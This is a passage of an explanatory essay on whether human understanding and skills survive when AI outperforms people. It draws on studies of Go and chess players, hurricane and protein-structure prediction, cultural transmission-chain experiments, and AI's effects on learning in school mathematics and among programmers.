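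Nearly everyone now reading these proofs trained before machines could produce them. Their success shows what people with that training can do with AI, but it is weak evidence of how students who start in 2027 will do. A loss of understanding may also take years to notice, as it did with foliations, where Thurston looked back after about 20 years and saw how few people still understood the subject.

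Better records would also help. Quanta Magazine reports that about half of new mathematics papers disclose using AI, and Johannes Schmitt, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, says some authors conceal it. Hexagon, a new preprint server, asks contributors how much of a paper they understand as well as how much of the text an AI wrote. Contributors may overstate their understanding. But if Hexagon keeps asking, and someone occasionally checks the answers by having contributors explain a proof, mathematicians could see whether the gap is growing.

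## Go, weather forecasting and protein structure: fields where machines already lead

Mathematicians have had only a few months to adjust to machines that can settle famous problems. Machines have been stronger than the best chess players for about 20 years and the best Go players for ten. Weather forecasters and structural biologists now rely on programs that beat their older methods at important tasks. People in these fields have had more time to learn from the machines, or to lose skills by relying on them.

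### How Go players improved

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. People who studied AlphaGo's games could see only its moves. From October 2017, they could use free programs such as Leela Zero to enter any position, see the program's estimate of who would win, and try their own moves to see how it would respond.

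Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, used the time between these releases to study what people learn from. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals made against human opponents between January 2014 and March 2020. For each position, they had a strong program choose a move. They then compared the program's estimate $V$ of the player's chance of winning after its own choice and after the player's:

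$$\text{gap} = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

If the program's move would give the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's own move gives 51%, the gap is 4 percentage points. The average gap was about 3.5 points, but half of the moves had a gap of less than 1.7, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the average.

Professionals improved after the free programs came out, but seeing only AlphaGo's moves seems to have made little difference. Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from AI when they can observe its reasoning. They use "reasoning" loosely, since the programs show win estimates and likely replies but don't explain them in words. Still, players could now try their own ideas and see what was wrong with them. The timing suggests that this helped but doesn't prove it, because by October 2017 players had also had 19 months to absorb AlphaGo's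 games.

Professional Go players doing military service in the South Korean army provide better evidence. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) summarises a study by Shin's group, which found that these players did not improve significantly without access to the new programs, while players with access did. The soldiers serve as a rough control group, though they may also have had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents. Bilalić and colleagues also summarise a study by Sukwoong Choi's group, which found that the quality of play rose by about two percentage points in less than two years after a free program appeared. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

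In 2023 Shin and other colleagues published a longer study in *PNAS*, covering more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They again scored moves against a program's choices, and counted a move as novel if it led to a sequence that had not appeared in earlier games. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions and more novel moves, and novel moves became associated with better play. This suggests that the programs encouraged people to explore. But players might have found some of the new moves with a program before the game, and the game records would not show this.

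### Memory and judgment

A Go professional can improve by memorising a program's moves without knowing why they are good. Memory helps most in the opening, where the same positions keep coming up. Later, players usually face positions they have never seen and have to use judgment.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fights on a board depend on one another, using the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. They added a stone at random and used a program to see which groups of stones and disputed areas it affected together. They recorded these links in a matrix and used its largest eigenvalue as a score for tension. Players can settle each fight separately when the score is low, but a single move can change the outcome of several fights when it is high.

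Tension in professional games changed little until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then stayed high. Professionals now play positions nearly as tense as those in games between strong programs. They could hardly have memorised such positions move by move, so Cerioli and colleagues have some reason to think that people learned a new style.

The title of their paper claims more than this. Tension began to rise eight years before AlphaGo, when programs were still far too weak to teach professionals much. Bilalić and colleagues put the best Go program before DeepMind's almost 2,000 Elo points below the best human, and a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Cerioli and colleagues also measured errors only in games after 2016. In positions that either side could still win, professionals made a serious error on 4.4% of moves, against 2.1% for a mixed group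 of programs. There is no matching figure for earlier professionals, so the evidence shows that people now enter more complicated positions, but not that they handle them better.

Long before AI, players also followed advice they could not fully check. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) recounts that in 1996 the great player Go Seigen criticised a popular eighth move in one opening. Professionals soon stopped playing it, although it had a respectable record of wins. A program that shows how it would punish the move gives them more evidence than a famous player's opinion does.

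These studies all rely on game records, so they measure how well people play, not whether players can explain a move to a pupil. Jeannot points out that even the strongest chess grandmasters cannot always explain why a program prefers one move to another in a complex position. This is why *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes an attempt to extract the ideas behind a program's moves and teach them to people.

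### Chess and the variety of play

Chess programs caught up with the best players between about 2002 and 2006. Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021 by the top 20 players, the top 20 under age 20 and the top 20 over 65. The best players improved gradually, whereas the juniors improved suddenly around 1999. Powerful home computers and the internet had arrived at about the same time, so nobody can say which helped the juniors more. A new generation of programs based on neural networks made no measurable difference to the best players in the late 2010s.

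Chess players had less left to learn by then, because the new programs were fewer than 30 Elo points stronger than programs that people already could not beat. In Go, programs went from far below the best human to more than 1,000 points above within a few years. Still, elite chess players did not get worse during the first decade or more in which machines outplayed them, which is reassuring about skill. They did play less accurately in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because of shorter time limits and tournaments played from home.

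In Henrich's model, variety allows learners to improve on their teachers. Beheim studied 118,348 Go games from 1600 to 2024 and measured variety by how many different pairs of opening moves people played and how evenly they used them. Variety was higher in the early 1980s, when the records included about half as many professional players, and reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory. It then rose moderately. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before AlphaGo.

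Beheim links the earlier decline to the merging of many small communities of players into a few large ones. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) also concludes that anyone who blames AI for convergence has to separate its effect from that of the networks through which people received it.

*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless reports that AI reduced diversity in Go. Both findings can be right, because Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves show that one family of openings branched widely in the internet years and lost many of its branches after 2016.

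There are similar hints in chess. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that the more AI analysis users of an online chess platform had used, the narrower the range of openings they played as a group. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style, though the survey measured their impressions, not their games. Individuals may therefore play better while the community tries a narrower range of openings and styles.

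AI may also change who stays in a profession. *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity* links AI to earlier retirement among professional players of shogi (Japanese chess). This could leave younger players with fewer experienced colleagues.

### Forecasting a hurricane

A physics-based weather forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which combines millions of observations with the previous forecast. The model divides the air into boxes, each with its own temperature, pressure, humidity and wind. It uses the equations of motion and heat to calculate what each box will contain a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the time being forecast. Many clouds and gusts are smaller than the boxes, so modellers approximate their effects with simpler formulas.

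Most machine-learned models contain no such equations. Developers typically train a neural network on about 40 years of reconstructed weather to predict the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. The network then uses its own prediction as the next starting point, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The whole forecast can run in about a minute on a single specialised chip, while a physics-based forecast needs a supercomputer.

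The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP reported in November 2026 that Google DeepMind's model predicts hurricanes three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead, and that the center ranks it among its best tools. In September, the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season so far. The model's forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better five days ahead, and its forecasts of their strength were about as good as the center's.

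The center's forecasters had AI models available when making those official forecasts. On these figures, their five-day paths would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's instead of relying on their own judgment. The figures cover only part of one season, and a few unusual storms could change the average. Forecasters also decide how far to trust each model for a particular storm and turn predicted paths into warnings for specific stretches of coast, work that a comparison of paths doesn't measure.

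Machine-learned weather models still depend on physics-based ones. Meteorologists use a physics-based model to reconstruct the past weather that the machine-learned models are trained on, and usually to estimate the starting state for each new forecast. Some researchers are trying to make forecasts without that estimate. Aardvark Weather, described in 2025, forecasts directly from observations, though its developers trained it partly on reconstructed weather.

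Rare events give forecasters another reason to keep the physics. In 2025 Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, leaving all category 3 to 5 hurricanes out of one version's training data. That version forecast ordinary weather as well as the others but could not accurately forecast category 5 storms, which were stronger than any it was trained on. Versions trained on strong storms from other oceans did show some skill, so the networks had learned something more general than a list of past storms. FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones may do better.

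Weather agencies have so far kept both physics-based and machine-learned models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running its own machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The American agency NOAA introduced AI models in December 2025 and reported that combining AI and physics-based forecasts worked better than using either alone. As long as that remains true, agencies have a practical reason to employ people who can run and improve the physical models. If the combination stopped helping, they would have to justify those jobs as insurance. The American government faced a similar decision about whether to keep the plant that made Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads.

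In weather forecasting, prediction is now mostly separate from understanding. Meteorologists know as much about the physics of hurricanes as they did in 2020, but some of their best forecasts no longer come from that knowledge.

### The shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, usually in well under a minute. It cannot find the shape by trying every possibility. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have $3^{100}$, or about $5 \times 10^{47}$, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, trying them all would take more than $10^{27}$ years. Biologists therefore wanted to know both which shape a chain ends up with and how it gets there.

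AlphaFold2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, largely solved the problem of predicting the final shape of many proteins. It compares a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two amino acids that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein. A neural network combines such clues with patterns learned from protein shapes that researchers measured experimentally over about 50 years. It outputs the position of each atom and a confidence score, but not the steps by which the protein folds.

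In 2022 the structural biologists Peter Moore, Wayne Hendrickson, Richard Henderson and Axel Brunger made this distinction in a letter to *Science*, *The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved*. That year Carlos Outeiral, Daniel Nissley and Charlotte Deane tested whether the intermediate shapes that AlphaFold2 and seven other programs produced on the way to an answer matched experimental evidence about how proteins fold. The programs captured some information about folding, but a trivial rule based on features such as chain length did better.

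AlphaFold2 may still have learned some physics. James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov found in 2022 that it could rate the quality of a proposed protein shape even without the sequences of related proteins, which suggests that it had learned roughly which shapes are stable. If so, biologists would still need to extract that knowledge and put it in a form they can use.

Experimental work has continued. An analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which Google DeepMind publicised in 2025, suggested that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures. AlphaFold2 may have helped them, but productive laboratories may also have been quicker to adopt it.

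The number of structures is also a poor measure of what students learn. To find a protein's shape with X-rays, researchers grow a crystal and measure the rays it scatters. The detector records the strength of the scattered waves but not how their peaks line up, which researchers also need to know. They often used to work this out by adding heavy atoms to the crystal and repeating the measurement. Now they can usually start from AlphaFold's prediction and adjust it to fit the data. They can still catch many wrong predictions by checking them against the data. But students have less reason to learn the older method, and a laboratory could publish more structures each year while fewer of its members could solve one without a prediction. The number of people who can do so would be a better measure of the state of the field.

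### Narrower topics and smaller teams

Studying one field at a time could miss changes across science. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against experts' labels. They found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

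Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues placed each paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less of this space than samples of other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers gathered around popular results without building much on each other's work.

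The 4.63% narrowing is a comparison between AI papers and other papers, and does not show that science as a whole became narrower. A small group of papers on fewer topics would narrow science only if their authors gave up other topics to write them. The study found that scientists use AI more in areas with plenty of data. AI may be drawing people towards those areas, or people who already worked there may have more use for it. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. Most of their evidence predates AI systems that can carry out research themselves, and they left out mathematics.

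Their figures on teams bear more directly on whether skills get passed on. Papers that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, meaning people who had not yet led a project, against 2.89 for other papers. The difference in established scientists was much smaller, 3.58 against 4.01. This fits Jeannot's suggestion that an institution may hire fewer doctoral students if an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years. But computational projects may need fewer junior scientists than laboratory work anyway. Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders about 1.4 years sooner than those who didn't, so they may have lost some training or needed less of it.

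### Checking a machine's answer for oneself

People can test a Go program's advice in seconds by playing a different move and watching what happens. A hurricane forecaster has to wait up to five days to learn whether a predicted path was right, and a biologist may need months to measure a protein's shape. Go players also have the clearest record of learning from machines, so fast checking may help people keep and extend their understanding.

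Fast feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Chess players can check moves as quickly as Go players can, but the best of them gained little from the newest programs. Forecasters find out how accurate they were within days of every storm, many times a season, but their official forecasts of storm paths were still worse than the model's in 2026. When a forecast fails, they cannot rerun the storm with one thing changed to see which of their ideas was wrong. They can do that in a physics-based model, which is another reason to keep one.

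Go players also have to compete without the machine, because tournament rules forbid them to consult a program during a game. A professional who has not learned from programs therefore loses to one who has. Forecasters and biologists, like doctors who read scans with AI, can consult the machine while they work, and the public is better off when they do. This gives them less reason to learn to do the work unaided.

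These comparisons cannot separate the causes, because the fields differ in many other ways and nobody assigned people to work with or without AI. The record is also short. A professional Go player who was 20 when AlphaGo won is 30 now, and learned the game from people. Players who have used programs since childhood are only beginning to teach others.

Mathematicians, like Go players, can use machines to test their ideas. They can propose a shortcut in a proof and often find out quickly whether Lean accepts it, or ask an AI system for a counterexample. But unlike Go players, mathematicians can use AI at every stage of their research, and once they have passed their examinations, they rarely have to prove a theorem without it.

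## Experiments on whether people keep what machines discover

In an experiment, researchers can choose who learns from a machine and who learns only from people, which they cannot do when they study Go records. They can also take the machine away and see whether people keep what it discovered. They often use a transmission chain, in which each participant learns from the one before, so a short session can imitate several generations.

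### A better path that soon disappeared

In *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022) recruited 177 people to play a planning game. Each puzzle had six positions, with two arrows leading out of each. A move along an arrow either gained 20 or 140 points or lost 20 or 100. Players had 15 seconds to choose the eight moves with the highest total score. In games like this, people tend to stop considering a route once they see a large loss on it, even if bigger gains follow.

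Before each attempt, players watched one earlier player's attempt at the same puzzle and saw its score. The researchers ran two chains of eight players for each of 800 puzzles. One chain had only people, and in the other the second player was an algorithm. They tuned the algorithm to score about as well as a person overall, but to be much more willing to accept large losses. If its path scored worse than the previous player's, it repeated that player's path.

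In half of the puzzles, avoiding large losses lowered a player's score. In the average chain for these puzzles, the first person saw a random path and entered a better one. The algorithm came second and often went through a loss that people would have avoided. The third player, who watched the algorithm's path, scored about 31 points more than the third player in an all-human chain. Scores in all-human chains rose by only about 4 points a generation, so this lead equaled roughly eight generations of progress. The fourth player, who saw only the third player's path, was about 13 points ahead, which could have been chance. The fifth through eighth players had no advantage.

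Players copied high-scoring paths more closely than low-scoring ones. But when two paths had the same score, players copied about 17% fewer moves from the algorithm's path than from a person's. They did not know which paths came from the algorithm, so prejudice against machines cannot explain the difference. In all-human chains, too, players copied less from paths with more large losses. The algorithm's solutions were apparently lost over time because they looked wrong to each new player.

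Learning was hard under these conditions because players saw one example for about 15 seconds and never got a second try at the same puzzle. They also passed on a path through a single puzzle, which is more like an entry in the printed table of weekdays than the rule behind the table. In a simulation, Brinkmann and colleagues found that the gain could last if algorithms kept appearing along the chain, as they do for Go players who train with programs every day.

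### A rule that outlasted the machines

Several of the same researchers then designed a game in which people could learn a general rule. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people make ten moves through a network that they could see only as they explored it. A player who always took the best immediate reward could earn at most 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 reached a region with rewards of 400 and could earn up to 2,650. Nobody played the same network twice, so players could not succeed by memorising a path.

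The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15, three of the first eight players were small neural networks trained for about five minutes. The other 15 had only people. Learners saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves with corrections, and tried each network themselves. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones.

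Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the rule unaided. In the mixed populations, 90% of the second generation chose to learn from a machine. Later generations could learn only from other people. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, each of these generations had at least one person who averaged more than 2,000 points, which was possible only with the rule. In the other six, nobody in the last generation did.

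The second generation averaged about 1,887 points in the mixed populations and 1,482 in the all-human ones. By the fifth generation, the averages were 1,815 and 1,586. The mixed populations' advantage had shrunk from 405 points to 229, more because the all-human populations improved than because the mixed ones declined. One of the all-human populations had found the rule by then, which raised the all-human average.

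Players also wrote down their strategy after learning. About 40% of the learners in the mixed populations described deliberately accepting losses, compared with 2% in the others. One advised players to "take a loss for the first three moves". The next generation never saw these notes, so people had worked out the rule by watching and copying moves. This is good evidence that the learners who described the rule understood what the machines were doing, though most learners in the mixed populations could not state it. A population counted as keeping the discovery even if only one of its eight members used it, much as people in a field can still understand a theorem when few of them can explain it.

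The study appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. Thomas Eisenmann, one of its lead researchers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that people may gain new skills from machine discoveries they can understand, instead of becoming more dependent on machines. The experiment supports the claim about skills better than the claim about dependence, because later generations had no machine to depend on and had to learn the rule or do without it. Mathematicians will usually still have the machine, and may not bother to learn to do what it can do for them.

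### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Chess is a harder test, because its experts have been looking for good ideas for centuries. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The 2025 version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, emphasises that the researchers started without knowing what these ideas were.

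AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, $v$. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly a position shows the concept. To find the weights, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the lists of numbers after $t$ moves of each, they looked for a small set of non-zero weights such that

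$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every } t$$

For example, if the preferred position gives the numbers 2, 5 and 1 and the rejected one gives 2, 3 and 4, the weights 0, 1 and 0 produce scores of 5 and 3. A real list has thousands of numbers, and the same weights have to work at every step. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find what AlphaZero avoided. They used only positions where two late versions of the program chose different moves, because these positions were likely to involve ideas it had learned late in training.

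Most of the resulting concepts were useless for teaching. To screen them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions showing a concept. They trained it on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared the results with those from training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from AlphaZero's games did not describe them consistently better than patterns from human games, which suggested that people might already know them. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would survive both stages.

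The four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in 12 or 16 positions, four for each concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in the same positions, with some of its calculations but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 positions before studying AlphaZero's moves and 24 of 52 new ones afterwards. Three improved from 0 to 5, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5 out of 12, and the fourth from 6 to 7 out of 16.

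One idea was to move a bishop to an apparently worse square first, provoking the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreat the bishop to its natural square. The advanced pawn weakened the opposing king's defences enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster who studied this idea solved none of its four positions beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Another concept involved gaining space while being a pawn behind. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in one such position rejected it in a later one because the opponent could try to keep the extra pawn. Players in the planning game had likewise been reluctant to copy a path that began with a loss. Several grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different move.

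The improvement is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary chess puzzles instead. The later positions may have been easier, or the grandmasters may simply have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves, which were the answers marked correct. They also did not test whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later or could teach them to a pupil.

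### A wheel that improved without an explanation

People can also keep and improve a technique they do not understand. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues gave people a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a critical study of the method, describes chains of five participants in which each person passed their results to the next. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at judging which of two new designs would be faster.

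The wheel accelerates more easily when its weights are close to the hub, and it gets a better start when they are placed so that gravity helps turn it. Participants could make progress without knowing either fact, by trying a few changes and passing on a design that worked. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough.

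In some chains, Derex and colleagues also let participants pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. The wheels did not improve noticeably faster as a result. Most people wrote about only one of the two effects, and people who inherited one of these theories explored fewer designs and understood less about the other effect. A partial explanation of a machine's result might mislead students in the same way if they thought it was complete.

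Other researchers think understanding matters more. Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues argue in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* that people improve technology partly by reasoning about how it works. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* cites a second experiment with the same kind of set-up, in which participants who understood the technology improved it more. The wheel experiment therefore shows that people can improve a technology without understanding it, but understanding may still help.

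In a field that relies on machines, researchers could go on using a machine's method, and even refine it, after everyone had stopped understanding it, so the method's continued success would not show that people understood it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that people who have copied a technique without its reasons may be unable to adapt it when materials or conditions change. The Royal Navy had this problem when it replaced lemons with limes, which were less effective against scurvy.

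The wheel experiment also depended on a stopwatch, which let participants see at once whether a change had helped and discard bad designs without a theory. Someone trying to improve an unexplained proof can use Lean to check whether a new version is valid, but has no similar measure of whether it is more illuminating.

### How many learners a discovery needs

Henrich's model predicts that larger groups are better at keeping difficult skills. Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with a computer game in which groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made their own. The nets were harder to make. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to keep both skills.

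*The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes a related experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, with tasks such as tying complicated knots. Groups whose learners could watch five people from the previous generation did markedly better than chains whose learners could watch only one.

Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with paper planes. Smaller populations increased their planes' flight distance the most, and the researchers concluded that larger populations help only under certain conditions. One possible reason is that flight distance also depends on the throw. A larger group offers more planes to copy, but a learner may choose one that flew far by luck.

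When learners can recognise a good example, having more of them could help a rule survive. Suppose that each person who watches someone use a rule has a 40% chance of learning it. With one learner per generation, the rule has less than a 3% chance of surviving four handovers. If eight people in each generation watch someone who knows it, the chance is about 93%. The mixed populations in the 2025 experiment did worse, with only nine of 15 keeping the rule. Some learners may have had nobody who knew the rule among the five people they could choose from.

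In a simulation accompanying that experiment, Brinkmann and colleagues found that the machines' discovery did not last if learners chose their teachers at random. A field may therefore gain little from having many researchers if students cannot tell whose methods are worth learning.

People may also lose a method that they have all learned properly. Yu and Thompson (2026) found this in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, an experiment that used discoveries made by people rather than machines. They asked 674 pairs to choose spaces in a virtual car park. Partners got a discount for choosing different spaces of the same colour and paid a heavy penalty for choosing the same space. Everyone first learned one of three complicated procedures that earlier pairs had invented, and had to predict those pairs' choices correctly in at least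 six of eight rounds before continuing.

Some people then played with a partner who had learned the same procedure, and others with a partner who had learned a different one. Half of the groups could exchange messages for up to five minutes halfway through. When partners could exchange messages, 59% of pairs with the same training and 52% of pairs with different training used one of the procedures they had learned. When they couldn't, only 24% of pairs with the same training and 11% of pairs with different training did. Some pairs with different training switched to a simpler method, often one without turn-taking, so one partner always got the better space.

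This experiment covered only one handover, and a mathematician can use a technique without coordinating every step with a colleague. But it shows that people who pass a test on a method may not use it later with others. Researchers who learned different accounts of the same machine-made proof might similarly fall back on whatever simple version they had in common, unless they had time to talk.

### What made a discovery teachable

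The best evidence about what makes a discovery teachable comes from the failed versions of the 2025 game. Brinkmann and colleagues needed a strategy that people could learn but would hardly ever find on their own, and it took them ten rounds of pilot studies to get one. In the first round, people could not repeat the winning strategy even after seeing it. In the second, the researchers gave people more time and a written description, but only four out of ten could reproduce or describe the strategy. Making the description more prominent in a later round did not noticeably help.

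The researchers made more progress by simplifying the discovery itself. In some early versions, players had to take an exact number of large losses, which few managed to learn. In the final version, they could follow a much shorter rule, which was to accept a loss whenever they saw one. The researchers also removed the roughly 9% of networks in which this rule did worse than taking immediate rewards, because these exceptions had confused people. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people copied the strategy without a mistake.

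These pilots were small, and the researchers often changed several things at once, but the results suggest that a short rule with no exceptions is much easier to pass on than a complicated rule with a good description. If the same is true of mathematics, a simpler proof may help people more than a better write-up of the machine's proof. Tao's last stage of digestion, canonicalization, includes finding a simpler proof.

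People also need a reason to choose the discovery over what they already do. Learners in the 2025 game saw the average scores of the players they could learn from, and could compare their own solution with their teacher's on each of four practice networks. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't give mathematics students this kind of comparison. A mathematics teacher could provide one by setting a problem that students can solve with the new method but not the old one.

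None of these experiments shows what share of machine discoveries people could keep. Schut and colleagues discarded nearly all of AlphaZero's concepts before a grandmaster saw any, and Brinkmann and colleagues redesigned their game until enough people could learn the strategy. The discoveries were also much smaller than a research proof. The main ideas of the first AI-assisted Euler proof resemble the discoveries that people could be taught, since Tao could learn them by phone. Nobody has yet found a similarly short description of how the theta lifts in the Riemann proof work.

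## Studies of what happens to people's own skills

Researchers, unlike the later players in the transmission chains, will usually still have the machine and can let it do work they used to do themselves. Heidari and Mohseni count the ability to do that work as part of a field's understanding, so it matters whether experienced people keep their skills and whether newcomers learn them.

### Skills people lose and skills they never learn

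A mathematician who has relied on an AI system to estimate integrals for ten years has probably become slow at estimating them, but might recover much of the skill with a few weeks' practice. A student who has always used the system never learned the skill. People call both problems deskilling, but they affect a field differently.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers with 40-year careers, so 25 retire each year. If newcomers stopped learning some skill today, 750 researchers would still have it in ten years, and a survey might find little wrong. After 40 years nobody would have it. If instead all 1,000 became rusty at once, a survey would show the problem immediately, but they could still regain the skill through practice and then teach it.

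*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of how people use AI mostly show them using skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether the next generation is forming those skills. These records are therefore likely to miss a slower loss of skills from one generation to the next. Experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI.

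### School mathematics with and without guardrails

In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school took part in a randomised trial of AI tutoring. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had a program much like ordinary ChatGPT, based on GPT-4. A third had a guarded version, which avoided giving away the answer and gave hints that teachers had helped to prepare.

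In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report that students who practised with an ordinary AI program scored 48% higher on practice problems than students who practised without AI. Those who used a version with guardrails scored 127% higher. On a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the ordinary program scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Bastani and colleagues think these students had relied on the program instead of learning to solve the problems themselves.

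Students with the guarded program did about as well in the exam as those without AI. The guardrails therefore prevented most of the harm, but the students' much better practice scores did not mean they had learned more. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both programs were very successful.

The trial involved one school and a few hours of teaching, and students took the exams soon after practising. The trial doesn't show what they remembered a year later, or whether they would have learned to use the ordinary program more sensibly. The model they used is now three years old. A better model might explain more clearly, but it would also be better at doing the work for them.

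Few studies of AI in schools can separate its effects from other differences between students. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, Stanford SCALE, 2026), a review of research on primary and secondary schooling, found 52 that could among 1,686 papers, or about 3%. The March edition had found 20. Only five of the studies of students added since then took place in American schools.

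The March edition of Stanford SCALE's review found that AI often improves students' work while they use it, but the gains can weaken or disappear when students work without it. Education Week reported in November that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, although neither use helped consistently. The Turkish results fit this pattern, but the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

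### Programmers learning an unfamiliar tool

Adults at work often have to learn something new while finishing a task. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without using AI, which covered Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

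The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the marks available. They also report it as an effect size, $d$, which compares the difference with how much individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{\text{difference between the group averages}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Here $d$ was 0.738. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would have scored higher than about 77% of those with it. But with only 26 people in each group, the true $d$ could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3.

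AI did not make the programmers significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes thinking about and typing their questions. The median programmer with AI ran into one error, compared with three for the median programmer without it. The two groups differed most on the quiz questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI learned from having to fix their own mistakes. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the number of mistakes.

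People also differed widely in how they used the assistant, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers who had AI into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
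| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

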